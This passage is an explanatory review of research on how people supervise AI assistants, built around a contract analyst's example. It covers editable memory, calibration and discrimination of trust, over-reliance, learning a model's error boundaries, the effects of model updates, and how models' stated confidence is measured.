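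The main objection to editable memory is that the user has to read every note, notice what is wrong and check again when the software adds more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more control can increase mental load and fatigue, and may leave people feeling less in control. The objection is weaker for a supervisor, because checking is her job and without editable memory she would have no direct way to correct a bad note that keeps spoiling drafts. But checking the memory page takes time away from the contracts, and the page may not list everything she needs to correct.

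Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this work with Fence, a prototype they built that applies standing rules. Users choose from 15 categories of information, such as health or finances, and the software keeps any conversation that contains them out of saved memory. Compared with a memory page alone, 12 of the 15 participants found the system's memory easier to understand with Fence, and trust and usability ratings also rose. Median mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants no longer had to clean up every disclosure, but they still had to set the rules and decide on exceptions. The hour-long sessions measured how well participants felt they understood the prototype's memory, not whether they were right.

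Automatic rules also make mistakes. In a separate test, the model that Fence uses to recognise sensitive information caught about 82% of the cases that the researchers had marked, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Fence also excludes whole conversations from memory, so if the analyst mentioned a colleague's illness while correcting a summary, her rule about amendments would be left out too, unless she noticed the warning and made an exception.

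Suppliers have begun to set similar rules themselves. According to Xu and colleagues, Anthropic introduced a setting in August 2026, after the FORGETMENOT tests, that keeps topics such as health and religious beliefs out of Claude's memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT may save sensitive information automatically, and recommends its Temporary Chat mode for people who want to avoid this. These defaults save users some work, but they differ between products and can change, so users still have to keep track of which rule applies.

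## Can people tell when a model knows the answer?

Even if the analyst knew exactly which notes her assistant had saved, she would still have to judge how likely today's draft is to be right about the governing law, which it gives as England. Researchers study this kind of judgement by showing people a model's answers, asking how confident they are in each one, and comparing their confidence with how often the answers are right.

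### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If someone is 90% confident in each of a large set of answers, about 90% of them should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

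ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |conf(*Bₘ*) − acc(*Bₘ*)|

*N* is the number of answers, |*Bₘ*| is the number in bin *m*, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin.

Suppose the analyst rates 100 of the assistant's answers. She is 90% confident in 60 of them, and 42 of those (70%) are right. She is 60% confident in the other 40, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between her confidence and the assistant's accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so her error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfect score is 0. The error doesn't show whether she is overconfident or underconfident, but here she is overconfident in both bins.

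Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC). They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and find how often the person was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. The analyst's 64 right and 36 wrong answers make 2,304 pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in 756 of them and equally confident in both answers in 1,152, so her AUC is (756 + 576) / 2,304, or about 0.58, which is barely better than chance.

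A person can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. If the analyst gave every answer 64% confidence, her calibration error would be 0 but her AUC would be 0.5. She would know how many errors to expect in a pile of summaries, but not which contracts to open. If she gave every right answer 30% and every wrong one 20%, she would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

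*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* makes the same distinction for language models, but calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose confidence signal is well calibrated but discriminates weakly. The model starts with an error rate of 25%, and to reduce that to 5%, it has to discard more than half of its right answers. A supervisor who is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones faces a similar trade-off between missing errors and rechecking good work.

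### How well people judged three models

The most direct evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 301 adults in the United States and compared their confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on ten subjects, with 350 questions selected for each model. GPT-4o-mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence but did not show it to participants. For the exam questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

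In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. For the exam questions, they then chose their own answer. The table gives these results and those for "matched wording", a change to the explanations that the researchers tried in a second experiment.

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
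|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Model | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Model | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People, ordinary explanation | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

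People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.6 for all three models. The models' own confidence had AUCs of at least 0.74, so their probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

The evidence on calibration is more mixed. People were much worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, the difference in calibration was only 0.024. People may also have looked more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 selected. Someone who expected 85% accuracy would have been right about the full set but overconfident in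 the experiment. But the selection of questions cannot explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 51% on the full set of exam questions and 50% on those selected.

Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at judging the answers. However, few of them had specialist knowledge, and the task gave them nothing to check an answer against. The analyst, by contrast, knows contracts and can open the amendment. The experiment more closely matches her situation when she is reading the draft and deciding whether to check it.

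### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation was long, short, or a bare statement of about nine words. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference small enough to be noise. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. If the analyst asks her assistant to explain the governing-law line more fully,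 she may well become more confident in it without being any better able to tell whether it is right.

The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To find out what would happen if it did, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when model confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. With these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

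This result is simulated, because nobody used an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. When they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, so a little more than half of the improvement remained. But another experiment, in which 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten in more varied language, produced similar gains.

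Wording matched to a model's confidence also conveys any errors in that confidence, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models, too, are overconfident on average. The supplier also has to build in the matching. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has given an answer, it may produce text that supports it. The experiments did not test either explanation.

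All three models are old, and there appears to be no direct replication with models released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the same high confidence in their answers may now be closer to the truth. That would improve people's calibration but not necessarily their discrimination. People were much better calibrated with GPT-4o-mini, the newest and most accurate of the three, than with the older models but discriminated no better, which fits this pattern. However, it was also the only model that answered trivia, so the difference in calibration may come from the questions.

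### Trust and reliance

These experiments mostly measured trust, meaning how likely people thought an answer was to be right. Reliance means acting on the answer, such as signing the draft without opening the contract. People usually rely more on answers they trust, but not always, because reliance also depends on what is at stake.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, found that people often verified output that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. These are self-reports, but the policy is sensible. If missing an error is 50 times as bad as having to check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%. The analyst would therefore be right to open the amendments even when 95% confident in the governing-law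 line.

Better beliefs do not always lead to better decisions. In the exam experiments, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they did not know enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. A supervisor can also open the source or ask a colleague, so knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to her even if she cannot correct it herself.

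People can also lose accuracy by overriding a model when it is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had participants discuss questions with GPT-3.5. After the conversation, the average probability they gave to the model's guess rose from 0.53 to 0.81, and their accuracy rose from a little over half to 71%. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants would have done better by accepting every guess, because overriding the model lost them more right answers than it gained.

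### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

To count errors of reliance, a researcher needs to know whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects | Under-reliance | Appropriate |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the person rejects. Each has its own denominator. If an assistant is wrong in two of 100 drafts, a supervisor who accepts every draft makes only two mistakes, but her over-reliance rate is 100%.

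Acceptance counts as reliance only if the AI influenced the decision. If the analyst had already read the amendment and concluded that English law applied, her agreement with the draft is not reliance. Experimenters can detect this influence by recording a person's answer before and after the advice. Steyvers and colleagues recorded only the answer afterwards, so the 82% agreement in their study includes questions that participants would have answered the same way alone. A decision to check is neither acceptance nor rejection, and counting every check as under-reliance would penalise careful supervisors.

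The overall acceptance rate does not reveal either kind of error. Suppose two supervisors each review 100 drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each accepts 80:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |

A and B each accept as many drafts as are right. But B would do just as well by choosing 80 drafts at random, and she accepts four times as many wrong drafts as A.

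Average trust is a poor guide to calibration for a similar reason. In the earlier example, the analyst was 90% confident in 60 answers and 60% confident in 40, so her average confidence was 78%. Suppose the first group still has 42 right answers, but the second now has 36. Overall accuracy then matches her average confidence at 78%, but she is 20 points too confident in the first group and 30 points too doubtful in the second. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24, which is worse than before.

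A survey of how much staff trust an assistant cannot detect any of this. Raising or lowering trust overall may just replace one kind of error with the other. In the example, a general warning about AI mistakes would make the analyst less overconfident in the first group but even more doubtful of the second, where the assistant is usually right.

### Can people learn to do better?

Practice helps people predict a model's mistakes when they find out whether their predictions were right. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people predicted when an AI called Vicki would answer questions about images wrongly. Those who received instant feedback during training were later 13.09 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the same images without feedback. The study had only 28 participants, spread over two tasks, and Vicki was far simpler than a current assistant.

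Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran a larger test with 200 people and a simulated AI. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw the AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots, along with its reported confidence, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The software told them the result immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time.

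Each participant judged predictions from one of four versions of the AI. One had a standard confidence scale, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and one was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard version, 55% to 87% with the overconfident one, 62% to 88% with the underconfident one and 42% to 69% with the reversed one. With the standard version, participants became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, rather than just trusting the AI more or less. The share of wrong predictions that they judged correct fell from 48% to 18%, and the share of right predictions that they judged wrong fell from 28% to 10%.

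The researchers describe this learning with an equation that converts the AI's reported confidence, *c*, into the person's own estimate that it is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the reported figure at face value. The estimated starting averages were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so on average participants treated a reported 50% as about 65% and a reported 90% as about 89%. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the difference between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and *v*. When the AI reports 90%, that difference is −0.89 if it is wrong and 0.11 if it is right. The equation allows different learning rates for right and wrong predictions, but people generally learn most from surprising results. The model reproduced 75%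 of participants' judgements.

With the reversed version, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% for each of the other versions. People can apparently adjust for an AI that is consistently overconfident or underconfident, but many struggle when its confidence means the opposite of what they expect.

These results are probably close to the best case. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the simulated AI's predictions correctly from its confidence. For real models answering factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts the AUC of model confidence at roughly 0.70 to 0.85. Participants also saw the AI's confidence as a number on every trial, with no persuasive text to distract them.

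Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instead tested what people learn from conversation. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how persuasive the assistant was after that record.

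When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time and those with an unhelpful record 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record had no reliable effect. Even after four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, these participants were no more wary of it. Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than build up as the assistant proved reliable. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

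Four conversations are not many, and the assistant had been told to argue for wrong answers, which may be more misleading than an ordinary mistake. The researchers also chose questions that people found difficult, and few of the 123 students in the first experiment could have spotted a bad argument about physics unaided. An experienced analyst, by contrast, might notice some errors in a contract summary without help.

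Still, she gets the kind of feedback that helped in these studies only when she compares the draft with the contract. If she does this only for drafts that look suspicious, she won't find out how often the convincing ones are wrong. She could find out by also checking a random sample. Her department could then calculate her over-reliance rate, if she records whether she would sign each draft before she looks at the contract.

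## How do people learn where an AI fails, and what happens when it is updated?

A supervisor who has used an AI assistant for months has seen which kinds of case it gets wrong, so she does not have to rely only on her confidence in a single answer. If an analyst knows that her assistant misses amendments that change the governing law, she can check those contracts herself and sign the rest. The line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. A supervisor who knows this boundary can predict mistakes, provided that she has learned it correctly and the supplier has not since changed it with an update.

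### Learning a boundary by trial and error

The best-known experiments predate chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a game set on an assembly line. In each round, an AI called Marvin labelled an object as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players saw the result after every round.

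The software decided at random what counted as a defect, so players could not learn to do Marvin's job and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as "wrong on every small circle". One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The player then lost money on small blue circles, and worked out that colour was irrelevant only after several more mistakes. Most of this player's bad decisions came before round 45.

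Bansal and colleagues describe how a person can make the rule too narrow (small red circles) or too broad (everything small). The analyst would make it too narrow if she distrusted the assistant only on contracts from last week's supplier, and too broad if she reread every contract with an attachment.

Players learned Marvin's mistakes more easily when the mistakes followed a simple rule. They earned more when one combination of features, such as red squares, covered all the mistakes than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

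Players also learned more slowly when Marvin's errors were less consistent. When Marvin was always right outside the rule but wrong only 70% or 85% of the time inside it, players still improved with practice. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the rule and 15% of the time outside it, they barely improved, and only about half chose the better action. This may be partly because accepting outside the rule, though still the better choice, earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) and lost the player 16 cents about one time in seven.

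Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. That probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

A language model's error boundary is likely to be harder to learn than Marvin's. The model may answer the same request differently on different days. Bansal and colleagues also point out that errors look random when they depend on something the person cannot see. If the assistant overlooks amendments in the middle of a long input, the analyst may find no pattern, because she sees a folder of separate files. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors, so she also has little research to guide her.

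### Generalising from one answer to another

Marvin did one job, whereas people use a language model for thousands of different tasks and can test it on only a few, so they have to infer how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalization function. It describes what a person believes about a model's chances on one question after seeing how it answered another.

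Researchers used an online survey to measure how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law to arithmetic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses.

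BERT could learn the patterns in these beliefs well enough to predict whether people would change their estimate on new pairs, with an AUC of 0.81. According to its predictions, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The patterns make sense for human experts but can mislead people about a model. Participants who saw that a model had correctly worked out an economic quantity became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question. Meta's Llama-2 70B got the first question right and the second wrong. It also correctly tracked footballers swapping positions in one question but failed on another with nearly the same wording. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar problem, which Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" in 2025. A model may define a concept such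 as metaphor correctly but fail to recognise examples of it, which would be easy for a person who understood the definition.

Such inferences can make a more capable model worse in use. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in practice people choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they have seen the model do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as:

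Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

Here *h* is the share of requests to model *f* that consist of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A better model answers more questions correctly, but people may also ask it more questions that it cannot answer.

In their example, two models can do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its users give it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind, and its users are impressed and give it all three kinds of question. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the stronger one gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses none, the stronger model scores 200 and the weaker one 100. If each wrong answer deducts 10 points, the stronger model scores −800 and the weaker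 one still scores 100.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with the beliefs BERT predicted people would hold. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who require 99% confidence because mistakes have serious consequences, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

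The evidence for that reversal is thin. The eight scores at the 99% level differ by only 0.013, they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs were predicted by BERT rather than measured in people using these models. At that level, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and hardly at all on how many it gets wrong. GPT-4 could come last and still do less harm because it makes fewer mistakes. A safer reading is that people are about as bad at anticipating a strong model's mistakes as a weak one's.

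The survey also leaves out most of what happens when someone works with an assistant for months. Participants saw one answer from an unnamed model and never learned whether their prediction was right. Marvin's players needed several mistakes to find the rule, but the survey could not measure how people combine evidence from several answers. Vafa and colleagues suggest that Bayes' rule might predict this combined effect from the one-question data, but they did not test it. They also pooled everyone's responses, although a contract analyst may draw quite different conclusions from a contract summary than other people would.

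### When an update moves the boundary

An update can make an AI more accurate overall but introduce errors where a supervisor has learned to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

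To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. Suppose the analyst's old model was right on 80 of 100 contracts and the new one is right on 90, but the new one is wrong on 8 that the old one got right.

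| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72/80 = 0.90. The update has halved the number of errors, but 8 of the remaining 10 are in contracts of a kind the analyst has learned to sign without checking. If she knew the old boundary perfectly and checked only the 20 contracts beyond it, she would have missed no errors before the update. With the same checks, she would now miss 8, and 18 of the 20 drafts she checked would already be right. At the rates in Marvin's game, her earnings would fall from 320 cents (80 × 4) to 160 (72 × 4 − 8 × 16). Once she learned the new boundary, they would rise to 360.

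The score counts every case the old model got right, whether or not anyone relied on the model's answer. If the analyst had always checked those 8 contracts, the new errors would do no harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a user's mental model, which requires only that the new model stay right in the cases where that user trusted the old one. A supplier with thousands of customers can rarely measure this for each of them.

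They tested the effect of updates in a 150-round version of Marvin's game. After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new mistakes were a subset of the old ones (for example, small blue squares instead of all blue squares), and these players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the updated Marvin made mistakes on objects it had labelled correctly before. These players earned less than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

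Ordinary retraining does not prevent such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but its compatibility with the first ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. These figures may be unusually low because the increase in training data was far larger than in a typical update. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. In these tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but a heavy one reduced it more.

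### Updates to language models

Language models also get some questions wrong after an update that they had answered correctly before. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose by 2.1 percentage points. Yet Qwen3 gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, a compatibility of 0.71. On school-level maths problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 right answers, a compatibility of 0.97.

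Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since the old model tended to have low confidence in them. Users may never have learned to rely on it for those questions. In the programming tests, the old model's confidence predicted losses much less well. Sheng and Lu also tried several other warning signs, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning on the multiple-choice questions. The study had no human users, so it shows how much an update can change where a model fails, but not how people cope with the change.

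Commercial models show similar losses, and the amount depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was updated to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The same update may therefore break different things for the analyst and for a colleague who words her requests differently.

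Updates are especially likely to break behavior that the prompt never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that the prompt either stated or left out. Large drops in performance were almost twice as common for the unstated requirements. When the prompt didn't ask for easily skimmed text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. If the analyst's assistant has always flagged unusual clauses without being told to, she may depend on that, and an update could stop it even if the assistant still follows every instruction.

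An update can make a system get questions wrong that it previously got right, even if the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a developer replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to use.

### How soon the learning expires

The five main updates that Sheng and Lu studied, all released between 2024 and 2025, came two to seven months after the previous version, with a median of three months. The GPT-4o versions in *What Prompts Don't Say*, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, are also about three months apart. Someone whose product always runs the latest model may therefore have only a few months to learn where each version fails, though a business may be able to keep an old version for a time after a new release.

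That is not long for occasional work. The player who worked out Marvin's rule needed about 45 rounds, even though the rule was simple and each result was immediate. An analyst who checks ten contracts a month would need four and a half months to see that many, and the supplier may well have released another version by then. She could still keep up with errors in routine work that she checks every day, but she would struggle with rare cases, which in contract work are often the expensive ones.

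Some of what she has learned still holds after an update. In the worked example, 72 of the 80 cases she trusted were still safe, but she did not know which 8 had changed.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Lessons can shorten the learning period. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) turned such descriptions into a course in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In their earlier work with a simulated AI, only half of the participants correctly described for themselves where it did well or badly, and that half did better at the task.

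The course starts with data on how people perform with and without the AI. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words, such as clear highways at night. Each lesson then has three steps:

1. The learner judges an example from the group, with the AI's answer on screen.
2. The software shows whether the learner and the AI were right.
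3. It describes the whole group, shows more examples, gives the accuracy of people and of the AI on them, and recommends using or ignoring the AI.

At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each condition. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time on their own. Working together, they were right 77.2% of the time without lessons and 82.6% with lessons, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who took a simpler course, which used another method to find the groups and left out the descriptions, reached 80.4% with the AI. Mozannar and colleagues credit the 2.2-point difference between the courses to their method, but it is little more than the standard error of the comparison, about 1.9, so practice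 with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

The same approach had no effect when people answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model was much better at the questions than the participants were (72.9% against 52.8%), and because its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already showed people when to be careful. All participants had also read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on some types of case, so the comparison measures only what the lessons added to that information.

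The analyst's situation partly resembles both tests. She can often do better than the assistant by opening the contract, as people sometimes could with the photographs, but the assistant produces text on many subjects, as in the exam questions. Neither test measured whether people remembered the lessons weeks later, or what happened when the model changed. After an update, an old lesson could do harm by leading people to rely on the AI in a group of cases where it is no longer reliable. New lessons require new data. Before producing the traffic-light lessons, the researchers had 25 people do the task with and without the AI.

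A cheaper option for a department is to keep a set of past contracts with known answers, rerun them after each update, and tell staff which kinds of contract the assistant now gets wrong. It should also run the old model twice, because some answers will change even without an update. A small set can miss rare faults. If an update breaks 1% of the cases the assistant used to get right, a test of 80 previously correct cases has about a 45% chance of including none of the broken ones (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Suppliers do not always announce changes, so the department would also have to rerun the set on a schedule.

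## Can an AI system say what it knows?

The analyst can use old contracts to learn which kinds of case an assistant tends to get wrong, but she still has to judge today's draft. She could simply ask the assistant how sure it is. If it replies that it is 90% confident that English law governs the contract, that figure would help her decide whether to open the amendments, provided it is well calibrated. Its calibration depends partly on how the model produces it.

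### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, they divide the probability of each answer letter by the total for all the letters:

*Pᵢ* = *pᵢ* / Σ *pⱼ*

If A has a probability of 0.60, B 0.15 and C 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, the model's confidence in A is its share of the total for A, B and C, which is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Calculating this requires access to the probabilities, which some suppliers do not provide. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the researchers could not obtain usable probabilities for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

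Answer probabilities also measure confidence in particular words. A model may look unsure because it divides its probability between "English law" and "the law of England and Wales", which mean the same thing. Written reasoning makes a model look sure, because once it has written "therefore the answer is C", C is almost certain to be its final answer, however weak the reasoning was.

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives its most common answer. If eight of ten drafts name English law, the score is 0.8. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but ten drafts take about ten times as much computation as one, and a person or a second model has to decide which answers mean the same thing. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the assistant always takes the governing law from the main agreement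 and ignores the amendments, all ten drafts may give the same wrong answer.

The analyst's method, asking the model to state its confidence, works with any assistant and takes a single request. But the model generates the number like any other text, so it need not match the underlying probabilities. Models also tend to give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which over 75% of confidence ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative results.

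### Overconfidence on hard questions

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities for their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they asked the model to judge whether its own answer was true, as the later trivia experiment with GPT-4o-mini did.

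Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated on them. The predicted probability rose when the context included the relevant source text. The analyst would want the same behavior from an assistant that may not have received an amendment.

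Later results are less encouraging for stated confidence, the only kind most users can see. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a study of 11 models on six sets of questions, which followed a plan the researchers had published in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

One set, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question while keeping everything else the same. The model receives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables. For a guess of *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is:

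*p* = Σ *Sᵢ* × *qᵢ*, for every age *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*

Here *Sᵢ* is the chance of surviving to age *i*, given the age already reached, and *qᵢ* is the chance of dying at that age. With a margin of one year, models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs in people. The analyst therefore cannot correct her assistant's figures by subtracting a fixed amount, because on routine contracts she might need to add to them.

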